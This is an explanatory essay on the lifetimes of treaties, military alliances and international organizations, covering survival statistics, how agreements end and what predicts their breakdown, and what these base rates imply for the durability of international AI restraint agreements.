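# How long treaties, alliances and international organizations last, and what this implies for AI restraint agreements

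## What it means for an agreement to end, and how lifetimes are measured

States have signed thousands of treaties, military alliances and charters of international organizations over the past two centuries, and researchers have traced how long many of them lasted. Some became inactive within months, while a few organizations from the nineteenth century still operate. This record is relevant to the newer idea of an AI restraint agreement, in which states agree to limit the development or deployment of advanced AI systems. Some of these agreements would have to hold for decades, so forecasters need to estimate how likely a limit signed today is to still bind states in 10, 30 or 50 years.

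There is no set of old AI agreements to count, so forecasters have to use base rates from other fields. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Alliances, international organizations and arms limits could each serve as the reference class. The base rate depends heavily on what counts as an ending and on how one treats agreements that haven't ended yet.

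### Treaties, alliances, organizations and regimes

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. A treaty's age depends on which starting date one chooses. Diplomats adopted the Convention, itself a treaty, in May 1969, but it entered into force only in January 1980.

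*Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006), a study of 304 bilateral alliances, defines an alliance as a formal agreement among independent states to cooperate militarily. Britain's alliance with Poland at the outbreak of the Second World War is an example. The study excludes pacts that contain only a promise not to attack, because they require no active coordination and probably end for different reasons. This may make it a little less relevant to limits on AI, which are also mostly promises to refrain.

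An international organization has at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings. The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, is one example. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) applies this definition to 561 organizations founded since 1815.

An international regime, the loosest of these terms, is the set of rules, norms and procedures that govern state behaviour in one area, whether or not they rest on a single treaty. Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, gave the standard definition, which adds shared principles to that list and requires participants' expectations to converge around all of them. One of his examples is the long-standing practices that protect foreign envoys. Krasner distinguishes regimes from agreements, which he sees as ad hoc and often one-off. A regime makes further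 agreements easier to reach and is supposed to outlast ordinary shifts in power and interest.

The categories overlap. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led bloc of the Cold War, was a treaty, an alliance and an international organization at once.

### How agreements end

Lawyers and political scientists use somewhat different lists. Put together, they give eight main routes:

- Expiry: the agreed term runs out and nobody extends it. The European Coal and Steel Community ended this way in 2002.
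- Agreed dissolution: the parties decide to stop, as the members of the Warsaw Pact did in 1991.
- Replacement by a successor: the United Nations formally took over several functions of the League of Nations when the League dissolved in 1946. Among alliances the nearest equivalent is renegotiation, for instance when two states swap a promise of mutual defence for a promise merely to consult.
- Merger or absorption: two European space organizations combined to form the European Space Agency in 1975.
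- Desuetude, the lapse of an agreement or organization through long disuse, without a formal ending: Eilstrup-Sangiovanni records it once an organization has shown no sign of activity for more than ten years.
- Withdrawal of key parties.
- Violation: one party breaks a major provision or repudiates the agreement early. Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938 ended the alliance between the two.
- Loss of independence: a party can no longer run its own foreign policy. Leeds and Savun code the British–Polish alliance as ending in 1939 for this reason, after the German invasion.

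The legal effect of withdrawal depends on the number of parties. The legal scholar Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties* (2012) that a bilateral treaty ends when either party leaves, while a multilateral one normally continues for the remaining parties. Exceptions include the Convention on the Political Rights of Women, which lapses if withdrawals leave it with fewer than six parties. The political effect is harder to predict. Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that some types of withdrawal hasten an organization's death, but that the exit of a dominant regional power can prompt reform and even the return of countries that had left.

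Violation doesn't always end an agreement. Leeds and Savun code an alliance as continuing if its members confirm that it does, even after apparent breaches. A regime without an organization has no charter to terminate. It ends only when its norms stop affecting what states do, which rarely happens on a particular date.

The labels can also mislead forecasters. In the alliance data, an agreement that reaches its scheduled end date counts as "fulfilled". That is probably a success if the threat the alliance was formed against has vanished, but when a limit on AI expires, every party becomes legally free to do what it had forbidden. For a forecaster asking whether AI will still be limited in year 30, an expiry in year 15 without a replacement is as much a failure as a breach that year.

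### Legal life and effective life

Whether an agreement lasts 10, 30 or 50 years depends on which lifetime is measured. Its legal life is how long it remains in force, and its effective life, which can be longer or shorter, is how long it still restrains anyone.

A treaty can remain legally in force after states stop complying with it, because international law doesn't treat non-performance as exit. Helfer points out that a state that tries to leave without meeting the treaty's conditions, and then stops complying, is still a party, though perhaps one in breach. In 1997, North Korea tried to quit the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN human rights treaty. The UN Secretary-General rejected the attempt, so in his view North Korea remained bound. We can't infer from this whether North Korea complied with the treaty.

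Organizations can also continue to exist while achieving little. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) sorted international economic organizations since 1950 by what they were doing. To count as alive, an organization had to meet at least once a year and make some progress towards its mandate. About 52% did. Another 38% or so were what Gray calls zombies, with open offices and some minimal activity but little progress towards their goals, and around 10% were essentially dead. Counting every organization that was still operating as alive would have put the living share near 90%.

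The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic agreement among North African states, shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agreement has ended. According to Gray, it was founded in 1988, went dormant within four months, held meetings until 1994, failed to hold a summit in 2001, and in 2012 met in full for the first time in eighteen years. A widely used dataset records it as existing throughout, but a coder who strictly applied a ten-year rule to its meetings would have declared it dead some years before the 2012 meeting.

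In the policy brief *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) warns against reading stagnation as failure, since an organization that keeps meeting preserves legal authority and working habits that its members may want later. That is fair for trade bodies, but it seems less reassuring for a restraint agreement, because a party could build what the agreement prohibits during a few years of stagnation. Meetings are also a poor measure of restraint, since states might observe a simple prohibition for decades without meeting, or meet every year while ignoring it.

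Krasner's distinction between secret and open breaches is more useful here. A regime weakens when practice drifts away from its rules, and an open breach can also challenge the underlying norm. Spies who pose as diplomats and governments that bug embassies hide what they do, which suggests that they still accept the norm in public. When groups acting with the Iranian government's approval seized American diplomats, they challenged the norm itself. By analogy, a secret project that exceeded an agreed limit on AI would damage the restraint but leave the norm intact, while a state that announced the same project would be attacking both.

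The effective life of an agreement or organization can also outlast its legal life. After the International Refugee Organization dissolved in 1952, the office of the UN High Commissioner for Refugees carried on many of its activities.

Most large datasets measure something close to legal life, because documents have dates. Measuring effective life requires judging what states would have done without the agreement, since a state that keeps to a limit may never have wanted to exceed it.

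### Hazard and survival

Two quantities describe how long a group of agreements lasts. The hazard rate is the chance that an agreement ends in a particular year if it has lasted until then. The survival function, written S(t), is the share of agreements that last at least t years. If S(30) is 0.4, then 40% of the agreements last at least 30 years.

In the simplest case the hazard h is the same every year. Then

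S(t) = exp(−ht)

and the median lifetime, the age by which half have ended, comes from setting S(t) to one half:

median = ln 2 / h ≈ 0.693 / h

Suppose h is 0.03, or about 3% a year. The median is 0.693 / 0.03, roughly 23 years. The share surviving is 74% after 10 years, 41% after 30 and 22% after 50. (Strictly, the formula treats risk as continuous. Multiplying 0.97 by itself thirty times gives 40% instead of 41%, a gap too small to matter here.)

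The formula can also be used to find the hazard that a target lifetime requires. For an agreement to have a 90% chance of lasting 30 years, its hazard has to stay near 0.35% a year, or about one chance in 285. A yearly risk that most diplomats would consider negligible therefore adds up over the periods that matter here.

### Agreements that have not ended yet

We have to estimate hazards from data, and the data always include agreements that are still in force. An agreement still in force when the study stops is a censored case, meaning that we know only its minimum lifetime. Dropping these cases and averaging the rest distorts the result, as six invented treaties in a study that stops in 2025 show.

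| Treaty | Began | Ended | Years observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1960 | 1965 | 5 |
| B | 1982 | 1990 | 8 |
| C | 1990 | 2002 | 12 |
| D | 1970 | 1995 | 25 |
| E | 2005 | still in force | 20 so far |
| F | 1975 | still in force | 50 so far |

The four treaties that ended lasted 12.5 years on average. But this figure omits the longest-lasting treaty in the sample because it has not ended yet. Counting E and F as if they had ended in 2025 raises the average to 20 years, which is still too low because both will last longer than they have so far.

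A better method counts the years at risk. The six treaties were in force for a combined 120 years, and four of them ended in that time, or one for every 30 treaty-years. Under a constant hazard, this gives h of about 0.033, a mean lifetime of 30 years and a median of about 21. The estimated chance of surviving 30 years is then 37%, compared with 9% under the shortcut.

Another method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, does not assume a constant hazard and instead recalculates the share of treaties surviving each time one ends. After treaties A, B and C end, three of the six remain, so S(12) is 50%. Treaty E leaves the count at age 20 because it has not been observed beyond that age, but it is not counted as having ended. Two treaties are still under observation when D ends at 25, so the estimate halves, from 50% to 25%. Six cases are too few to make these numbers very reliable, but the shortcut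 generally errs in the same direction as it does here.

Published averages have the same problem. Leeds and Savun report a mean of 9.3 years for alliances, which excludes their 44 censored cases. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni gives an average age at death of 23 years for defunct organizations, but notes that this isn't the life expectancy of an organization. In 2015, 343 of the 561 organizations in her data still existed.

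### Does an agreement grow safer with age?

If the hazard is constant, a treaty in its fortieth year runs the same risk of ending as one in its second. But the hazard might fall with age as officials gain expertise and governments build their own routines around the agreement. It might also rise as the world drifts away from the conditions under which states signed, which is roughly the mechanism described in the alliance research. A limit written for one generation of technology could become more likely to end in this way as the technology changes. With a fixed term, the risk is low for years and then spikes at the renewal date.

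Researchers often find that the hazard for real agreements falls with age, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni does for organizations. This pattern can appear even if no individual agreement becomes more durable as it ages.

Suppose 100 fragile agreements have a constant hazard of 10% a year and 100 sturdy ones have a constant hazard of 1%. The average hazard starts at 5.5%. After 10 years, about 37 fragile and 90 sturdy agreements remain, and the average has dropped to 3.6%. After 30 years, about 5 fragile and 74 sturdy ones remain, and the average is 1.6%. The average falls because most of the fragile agreements have ended, even though each remaining agreement is as likely to end in a given year as it was at the start.

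Leeds and Savun tested for hidden differences of this sort and found no sign of them in their alliance models, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cautions that the age effect among organizations may partly reflect the circumstances in which states founded them. A forecast has to treat a new AI agreement as starting at age zero, with the hazard of young agreements rather than the low hazard of an old organization like the Universal Postal Union, however long its founders intend it to last.

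One point on a survival curve doesn't determine the others. In the mixed group, 40% of agreements survive to 30 years, almost the same as in the earlier example with a constant 3% hazard. But at 10 years, 64% of the mixed group survives, compared with 74% in the constant-hazard example, and at 50 years the figures are 31% and 22%.

### When several endings compete

So far every ending has counted the same. Competing risks analysis, a statistical method, instead treats each way of ending, such as violation or renegotiation, as a separate hazard. An agreement faces all of these hazards at once, and whichever happens first ends it.

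Separate hazards add up, so the earlier 3% yearly hazard could consist of a 1% risk of violation and a 2% risk of renegotiation. If both risks stay constant, 41% of agreements survive in their original form after 30 years, as before, while about 20% have ended in violation and about 40% in renegotiation. If the renegotiated versions keep the restraint and carry the same 1% yearly risk of violation, the chance of getting through 30 years without a violation is 74%. Whether the chance of lasting 30 years is 41% or 74% therefore depends on whether renegotiation counts as an ending.

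To estimate each hazard separately, Leeds and Savun assume that the risks are independent once they have accounted for the characteristics they measure. That assumption may not hold because, as they observe, a leader with good reason to abandon an alliance is well placed to extract new terms from the ally. The threat of violation can therefore lead to renegotiation, and if the measured characteristics do not capture that threat, the separate estimates will be inaccurate.

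### What every dataset leaves out or has to decide

All the datasets discussed below contain only agreements that states were willing to sign, so they leave out proposals that failed in negotiation. The alliance researchers' theory accounts for this by assuming that leaders form an alliance when they expect the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. Some scholars whom Gray cites go further and argue that states join only organizations that ask for behaviour they would have adopted anyway.

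This could push a forecast in either direction. If states mostly sign when cooperation is easy, the record overstates how long a hard agreement that governments sign reluctantly under pressure of events would last. But a limit that survived a very difficult negotiation might have unusually committed backers and so last longer. The base rate measures only how long agreements last once states have signed them. To estimate the chance that a working limit exists in 2056, a forecaster has to multiply the chance that a signed agreement lasts until then by the chance that states sign one at all.

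Coders also have to decide whether an organization has died when a successor replaces it. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts a death if the replacement brings significant changes in membership, mandate or function, but not if only the name changes. By that rule, 218 of her 561 organizations, or 39%, have died. She then reruns her statistical analysis counting only expiry, dissolution and desuetude as deaths, which lowers the total to 110, or about 20%.

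When the same two states form a new alliance, Leeds and Savun compare its primary obligations with those of the old one. If the obligations are the same, they treat the old alliance as censored, and if the obligations differ, they record a renegotiation. This rule comes closer to what matters for AI because it depends on whether the promise itself carried over. It wouldn't settle every case, though, because parties can disagree about whether a regime has changed. Krasner describes how industrialized countries regarded special trade preferences for poorer ones as a temporary departure within the existing trade regime, while speakers for the developing world saw the same preferences as a change of the regime itself.

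## How long military alliances last

Small and Singer's early list, *Formal Alliances, 1816-1965*, recorded the members, duration and type of every alliance they could find. Leeds and Savun also recorded how alliances ended. They followed 304 bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989 until each one ended or until the end of 2001, using the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions dataset, which covers what each agreement requires of its members. They excluded alliances among three or more states, including NATO, because members can leave on different dates.

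### How 304 alliances ended

More alliances ended in violation than in any other way. The 2006 draft of the study gives these counts and average lifetimes:

| How the alliance ended | Number | Mean lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Violation or early abrogation | 105 | 8.8 years |
| Renegotiation of the main obligations | 75 | 14.3 years |
| Fulfilment (end of the agreed term) | 47 | 7.9 years |
| A member's loss of independence | 33 | 11.2 years |
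| Censored | 44 | not averaged |

Violation and renegotiation together ended 180 alliances, or 59% of the sample. Of the 44 censored alliances, 27 were still in force at the end of 2001, and new agreements with the same main obligations had replaced the other 17.

The reported mean of 9.3 years for the 260 alliances that ended doesn't match the table. Weighting the table's four averages by the number of cases gives about 10.6 years, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

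Dividing the number of endings by the total years alliances were at risk gives a better estimate, because it includes the censored alliances. The statistical models in the draft cover 3,878 alliance-years, and 260 endings in that time come to about 6.7% a year. If the hazard were constant, the mean lifetime would be about 15 years and the median about 10, and only 13% of alliances would last 30 years. These figures are rough, because the models omit 15 of the 304 alliances and the hazard was probably not constant. The rate for violations alone is about 2.7% a year. If violation were the only way an alliance could end, around 44% would last 30 years.

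These lifetimes mostly measure how long alliances remained legally in force. Where Leeds and Savun found no sign of an ending and no expiry date, they assumed that the alliance continued. Kenya had a defence pact with Ethiopia but took no active part in Ethiopia's war with Somalia in 1977–78. Kenya and Ethiopia reaffirmed the pact afterwards, so it counts as unbroken. A change of government counts as an ending only if the new rulers announce that the alliance is over. The Soviet government renounced all of Russia's alliances in 1917, but the Russian government committed in 1991 to continuing the Soviet Union's agreements.

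### Why duration is a poor measure of reliability

Alliances that ended on schedule were the shortest-lived of all, lasting 7.9 years on average, almost a year less than alliances that one party broke. Only an alliance with a fixed term can end on schedule, and that term limits how long it can last.

Ranking alliances by duration can place a broken pact above one that was kept. Suppose two states ally for five years against a common enemy, keep every promise, and let the pact lapse once the enemy is no longer a danger. Their pact would rank below a twenty-year pact that one member broke in year twelve. Similarly, a five-year freeze on some type of AI training that every party observed to the last day would rank below a permanent ban that one party broke in its seventh year.

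Renegotiated alliances lasted longest before their terms changed, at 14.3 years. But renegotiation can either strengthen or weaken the allies' promises. Leeds and Savun counted 39 cases in which the new agreement had weaker obligations. The causes of these cases were more like those of violations than the causes of other renegotiations were, though Leeds and Savun were wary of drawing conclusions from so few cases. Replacing a restraint agreement with a weaker one could be a loss even though the parties kept cooperating.

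### Changes that end alliances early

Leeds and Savun expected an alliance to become vulnerable when conditions change from those at signing. To test this, they compared each year of an alliance with the year it began, and estimated how particular changes affect the hazard of a premature ending, meaning violation or renegotiation. Their percentages are relative to the existing hazard, so an 88% increase raises a yearly risk of 5% to 9.4%.

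That 88% is their estimate for a shift in the power of either member. They measured power as a state's share of the world total on a six-component index, and counted any rise or fall of more than 10% since the alliance began. Both directions matter because a weaker ally has less to offer, while a stronger one needs less help and may prefer its freedom. Because the index measures shares, a state whose own resources stay the same can still cross the threshold if others grow. The result held when they tried thresholds from 5% to 30%.

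A change in either member's domestic institutions raised the hazard by 53%. Only changes of at least two points on an 11-point scale of democracy or autocracy counted, so an ordinary change of leader wouldn't normally qualify.

The evidence on outside threats is weaker. Leeds and Savun measured the threat to each member by adding up the capabilities of neighbours and global powers that were not its allies and whose foreign policies differed from its own. When this total had fallen by more than 30% for either member, the hazard was 62% higher. At other thresholds between 10% and 50%, the estimate stayed positive but was not statistically significant.

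NATO is hard to explain for any theory that treats threat as the main reason alliances last. Leva's *The Weaker Voice in Asymmetric Alliances* describes how some theorists expected NATO to dissolve once the Soviet Union was gone. When it survived, others argued that its members had already developed procedures and working habits, which they could turn to new problems with less effort than building a new body would take. A single alliance can't settle the argument, but NATO does show that an alliance can outlast its original enemy.

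The largest estimate is for years when either member formed an alliance with an outside state. The hazard in those years was 226% higher, or more than three times the usual level. Leeds and Savun think this number is misleading, because a leader who already wants to leave an alliance has good reason to find another one first. The new pact is then often a result of the wish to leave.

The published article, Leeds and Savun's *Terminating Alliances* (2007), looks more narrowly at opportunistic abrogation, in which a state abandons the alliance in violation of its terms. Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, report the published estimates as increases of 152% for a change in power, 77% for a change in domestic institutions and 128% for a new outside alliance. The draft's separate estimates for violation are close, at about 154%, 76% and 119%. The published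 abstract names all three changes as examples and doesn't mention falling threat.

So the 88% figure understates how much power shifts threaten compliance, because it combines violation with renegotiation, and a change in power had no clear effect on renegotiation. In this sample, a shift in allies' relative strength mostly made it more likely that one of them would break the agreement.

### Membership and design

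Leeds and Savun also examined who the members were and what the agreement contained. The table shows the coefficients of their competing risks models as percentage changes in each hazard.

| Feature of the alliance | Violation | Renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| One democratic member instead of none | −55% | no clear effect |
| A major power allied with a minor one | −59% | −46% |
| Cooperation on non-military issues | −62% | no clear effect |
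| Formal ratification | no clear effect | −60% (weak evidence) |
| Specified duration | no clear effect | +168% |
| Peacetime military coordination (one step on a three-level scale) | +102% | no clear effect |

About half of the alliances included nonmilitary promises, such as economic cooperation, a territorial settlement or guarantees for minorities. These alliances were violated less often than purely military ones. The usual explanation is that a leader who breaks the military promise also risks losing the other benefits.

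Leeds and Savun predicted that formal treaties requiring ratification would be harder to break and harder to renegotiate than agreements that leaders made on their own authority. They found some evidence that these treaties were harder to renegotiate, but none that they were harder to break.

More encouragingly, alliances with a specified duration were far more likely than others to end in renegotiation and no more likely to end in violation. The renegotiations may be more common because the end of a term gives both sides an occasion to revise the deal. The draft defines specified duration fairly broadly, including agreements that set out conditions for termination as well as those with an expiry date, and 70% of the sample qualified.

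Alliances with more peacetime military coordination, such as integrated command, new bases and joint defence policy, were more likely to be violated. Each step up Leeds and Savun's scale of coordination doubled the hazard of violation, which implies a roughly fourfold increase from alliances with no such provisions to the most integrated ones. They had expected allies who had invested this much to be reluctant to break with each other. They offer no clear explanation, but suggest that some ambitious agreements collapse in quarrels over implementation before they are fully working. In 1980, for example, Syria and Libya agreed on complete military integration and soon fell out over how to carry it out.

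This might be a warning for AI agreements that depend on elaborate joint institutions, which would also require a lot from their members early on. The parallel is loose, though, because the variable measures joint military planning and provides little evidence about inspections or monitoring.

All of these design effects are hard to interpret because leaders choose the design. States on good terms may be more willing to add economic promises, and would also be less likely to betray each other without them. Leaders who fear betrayal may insist on tighter military coordination. Leeds and Savun acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a clause from the effect of the circumstances that led to it. Attaching a trade deal to a limit on AI therefore might not cut the risk of a breach between two rivals by 62%.

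### Are democracies more reliable?

The democracy result is the most disputed. The 55% reduction is for alliances with one democratic member instead of none, and the same estimate implies a reduction of about 79% when both members are democracies. But only 7% of the alliances in the sample, or about 21, were between two democracies.

Later research gives some support to the view that democratic institutions keep foreign policy steady when the governing party changes. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel studied what happened to bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001 when a new leader came to power with a different base of support in society. Such a change made abrogation nearly four times as likely in non-democracies, according to Kimball and Alatassi's summary, but made no difference in democracies.

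Nieman and Gibler disagree in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, arguing that reliability depends on a state's strategic position and how many opportunities it has to renege. If democracies tend to be in safer regions, they would face fewer hard choices and look more reliable even if their institutions contributed nothing. It seems unwise to assume that democratic members make an agreement much more reliable until researchers have more convincingly separated the effects of institutions from those of strategic position.

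### Where the earlier studies disagree

Earlier studies of the questions Leeds and Savun examined had produced mixed results. Morrow (1991) argued that in alliances between a major and a minor power, the major power often provides security in exchange for support on other issues. He expected these alliances to last longer than alliances between equals and found that they did. Gaubatz (1996) found that alliances involving democracies last longer.

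Bennett (1997), in *Testing alternative models of alliance duration*, tested Morrow's theory against three others, using 207 alliances from 1816 to 1984. One treats alliances as a way to pool military strength, another focuses on domestic politics, and the third holds that alliances grow sturdier as they become institutions. Bennett did not find that unequal alliances lasted longer or that regime change had a significant effect. He also found no support for a hypothesis about shifts in power between allies and their enemies.

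Leeds and Savun's results agree with Morrow's on unequal alliances and contradict Bennett's on regime change. Some of this probably comes from how the researchers measured change. Morrow and Bennett divided the life of each alliance into five-year periods and asked whether a large change in one period made an ending in that period more likely. Leeds and Savun compared each year with the year of signing, which picks up gradual change. If a state's share of world power grows by 3% every five years, no single period contains a large change, but after twenty years the share is almost 13% above its starting point and has crossed the 10% threshold.

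The studies also differ in what they count as an ending. The length of democracies' alliances is a poor test of the theory that democracies avoid breaking their word, because a short alliance may have ended as planned. Leeds and Savun make this objection to Gaubatz's work. The studies also use different samples, so it's hard to tell how much each difference contributed to their disagreement.

None of these approaches identifies which ally left. Leeds and Savun analysed each alliance as a whole because former allies tend to blame each other. Leva thinks this omits something important about unequal alliances, because the weaker ally is often the one that leaves. Egypt ended its alliance with Britain in 1951 to gain more autonomy, while Iraq, also a junior partner of Britain, secured a new agreement in 1955 that improved its regional standing. In the mid-1980s, New Zealand moved away from ANZUS,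 its security pact with the United States and Australia, while Australia drew closer to Washington. Leva's explanation is that weaker allies tend to stay when the stronger one accommodates their demands. *Holding Hands While Parting Ways*, a dissertation on bilateral alliances between 1945 and 2001, makes the compatible argument that discontented allies are more likely to revise a treaty when they can show that they are still committed and can identify terms both sides would accept.

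### Do allies keep their promises in war?

An alliance can remain in force for decades untested. The clearest test is a war that triggers its obligations, and estimates of how often allies then do what they promised have varied widely.

Sabrosky (1980) found that states honored only about a quarter of their alliances when war came, which suggested that alliances were close to worthless. Leeds, Long and Mitchell, in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, arrived at 74.5% by checking what each treaty required. Many alliances apply only to a conflict with a particular enemy or in a particular region, and many don't oblige members to fight. If two states have promised only to consult each other in a crisis and one is attacked, the other keeps its promise by consulting, even if it stays out of the war. A researcher who counts only allies that fight together would record that as a failure. If the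 attacker is a country that the treaty doesn't cover, the war doesn't test the promise.

This correction seems right if the question is whether states keep their word. It also shows that states can comply at a high rate by promising little. An AI agreement that only required consultation before large training runs might have an excellent compliance record without restraining anyone.

*Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) updated the data to cover 1816 to 2003. It found that 50% of alliance commitments were fulfilled in war, with a sharp difference between the earlier and later parts of the period. The figure of about 75% came from data that ended in 1944, so the more recent record is probably worse. This makes 50% the safer starting point for a forecast.

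But the alliances tested by war are not a random sample. Leeds (2003), as summarized by Kimball and Alatassi, argues that before attacking, states look for signs that a target's allies are unreliable. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 of 100 alliances are reliable and 20 are not, and that attackers can roughly tell which. They attack members of 4 reliable alliances and 10 unreliable ones. Only the reliable allies fight, so the observed reliability rate is 4 out of 14, or 29%, even though 80% of the alliances would have held. Most of the reliable alliances deterred attack, so a count of wartime behaviour leaves them out.

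Leeds also found that major powers and non-democracies were more likely to break their promises in war, and that major powers often let down minor ones. Her explanation is that other states find it hard to punish major powers. This needn't contradict the finding that unequal alliances rarely end in violation, because a minor power may keep an alliance with a protector that has failed it once. Leeds's finding is still bad news for AI restraint agreements, where compliance by major powers matters most.

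Most alliance violations happen outside war. Kimball and Alatassi counted 66 violated alliances in the period they studied, and only 15 of the violations took place during a war.

Kimball and Alatassi also asked whether states that violate an alliance lose future allies. Gibler (2008) had found that leaders who violated an alliance were less likely to form new ones. Kimball and Alatassi took 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950 and checked which of them formed another after 1949. Of the 18 states responsible for a violation, 17 did so, compared with 31 of the 42 that had kept their word. The comparison is crude, since it doesn't consider how long the violators had to wait or what terms they had to accept, and powerful states may be both more willing to break promises and more attractive as allies. But nearly all the violators did form new alliances, so fear of losing future partners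 may be a fairly weak reason to keep an agreement.

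## How long international organizations last

International organizations have typically lasted much longer than alliances, but more than a third of them have ended, about half of those within twenty years. An alliance may be little more than a written promise, but an organization also has staff, a headquarters and regular meetings. Most theories of international relations predict that these make an organization hard to end, and they are partly right.

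### Why theorists expected organizations to last

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes three groups of theorists who expect international organizations to last. Rational institutionalists such as Robert Keohane argue that states keep an imperfect organization as long as its benefits exceed the cost of running it, because negotiating a new one is difficult and the result is uncertain. The benefits also grow with use, as officials gain expertise and more states adapt to the rules. When a new problem comes up, giving it to an existing body is usually easier than founding another.

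Constructivists, who study norms and identities, argue that officials who work under the same rules long enough come to take those rules for granted. Organizational theorists point to the staff, who want to keep their jobs and look for a new task once the original one is finished.

Realists argue instead that powerful states create institutions to serve their own interests. They therefore expect an organization to change or disappear when power shifts to other states, perhaps with a delay because governments don't constantly reassess what they want.

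The European Commission for the Danube gives some support to both sides. *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2020) traces its history from 1856, when a peace treaty established it to keep the river open to shipping. It collected tolls, borrowed on private markets and issued binding rules without asking its members first. When the Austro-Prussian War nearly bankrupted it in 1866, it sold bonds backed by future tolls. After the First World War the victors expelled Russia and Turkey but kept the commission. Germany stopped cooperating in 1936 and declared it dissolved in 1940. By 1948 the Soviet Union controlled the votes of all but one of the states along the river, and it refused to restore free navigation under a revised commission. The similar commission for the Rhine, which stayed under the control of the Western allies, still operates.

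### How many have died, and how

Of the 218 dead organizations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, 22% died within ten years of their founding and 51% within twenty. (Her later article gives 216 deaths, so she seems to have revised a few cases.) But 11 of the 24 organizations founded before 1900 were still operating in 2015, so organizations don't necessarily die as they get older.

Debre and Dijkstra's *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (2020) analyzes 150 organizations, including those that still exist, and finds a median lifetime of about 65 years, compared with the mean age at death of 23 years. The rough estimate for alliances was 10 years. If the risk of dying were the same every year, a median of 65 years would mean that 73% of organizations reach the age of 30. The true share is probably lower, because the risk is highest in the early decades. Debre and Dijkstra also added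 a few prominent bodies, such as the UN and NATO, to an otherwise random sample, which may raise the median slightly.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni gives these counts for how organizations ended, which add up to 217, one short of her total:

| How the organization ended | Number |
|---|---|
| Replacement by a successor | 61 |
| Dissolution by its members | 58 |
| Desuetude | 48 |
| Merger or absorption | 40 |
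| Expiry of the founding treaty | 4 |
| Unknown | 6 |

Nearly half of the dead organizations (101) were replaced or merged, so another body usually carried on at least some of their work. For example, a Central Asian economic community changed its name in 2001 and joined a larger Eurasian community in 2005, which was replaced by the Eurasian Economic Union in 2015. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) leaves out most replacements and mergers and reports fewer deaths, 140 out of 534 organizations, or 26%.

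Most founding treaties have no end date, so few organizations could have expired. Only four did, but this doesn't show that fixed terms are safe. The data on organizations therefore provide little evidence about an AI agreement that has to be renewed every ten years.

### Why deaths cluster

The risk of death has varied greatly over time. The table gives deaths in each decade as a share of the organizations that existed in it.

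| Decade | Share that died |
|---|---|
| 1900s | 4% |
| 1910s | 19% |
| 1920s | 18% |
| 1930s | 25% |
| 1940s | 29% |
| 1950s | 18% |
| 1960s | 16% |
| 1970s | 12% |
| 1980s | 5% |
| 1990s | 18% |
| 2000s | 8% |

Multiplying these rates together gives an organization that faced the average risk in each decade about a 43% chance of surviving the thirty years from 1920 to 1949, and about a 72% chance of surviving those from 1980 to 2009. A forecaster who uses organizations as the reference class therefore needs to estimate how likely a major war or comparable upheaval is during the life of the agreement.

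Deaths were also concentrated in the regions where the upheaval took place. In Europe, 78% of regional organizations died in the 1930s and 67% in the 1940s. In Africa, deaths peaked during decolonization, when 50% died in the 1950s and 60% in the 1960s.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni tested the link more directly by dividing the years since 1900 into calm and turbulent periods, mostly according to how quickly relative power was shifting among major states. Between 18% and 35% of organizations died per decade in the turbulent periods, compared with 8% or less in every calm period except 1950–55, when the rate was 19%.

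Shocks end organizations in several ways. A shift in power can leave an organization without its main patron, or remove the problem it was meant to solve. The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, a US-led pact against communism, dissolved in the 1970s after the United States and China improved their relations. That decade was calm globally, so a regional change can be enough to end an organization. War and economic depression also stop delegates from travelling and governments from paying. The International Commission on the Teaching of Mathematics ended in 1939 for reasons like these, although its work had nothing to do with the war.

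Organizations with their own income were better protected from closure. Governments founded the Bank for International Settlements in 1930, mainly to handle German war reparations, which ended two years later. The bank turned to its other task, cooperation among central banks, and paid for itself. In 1944 the Bretton Woods conference, which designed the postwar monetary system, called for the bank's liquidation, but European central bankers lobbied to keep it, and it still exists. An AI agency could similarly outlive the limits it was created to enforce.

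### Which organizations survive

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni estimated how an organization's features affect its hazard. Converted into percentages, her main results for all deaths and for the narrower count are:

| Feature | All deaths | Expiry, dissolution and desuetude only |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more members | −27% | −36% |
| European instead of global | about 7 times the hazard | no clear effect |
| Technical or scientific instead of economic | −40% | −53% |
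| Social instead of economic | −27% (weak evidence) | −49% |
| Security instead of economic | no clear effect | +79% |

Large organizations may last longer because they have more money, more staff and more governments with an interest in keeping them. A global body can also lose the support of one region and remain useful in others, whereas a body with three members ceases to be an international organization if one leaves. The greater durability of large organizations is somewhat surprising, because small groups of similar states usually find it easier to reach an initial agreement.

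But some of the apparent protection from having more members is probably a result of an organization's success. The model uses the number of members at the end of an organization's life, or in 2015 if it still existed. By then, successful organizations have attracted members and failing ones have lost them.

I would also be cautious about the sevenfold figure for Europe.

The effect largely disappears once replacements and mergers no longer count as deaths, which suggests that European states often reorganized their cooperation instead of abandoning it. In the same model, organizations with restricted membership have a much lower hazard than open ones, although the article's text describes open organizations as safer. The raw gap is more modest, with 28% of global organizations having died, compared with 41% of regional ones.

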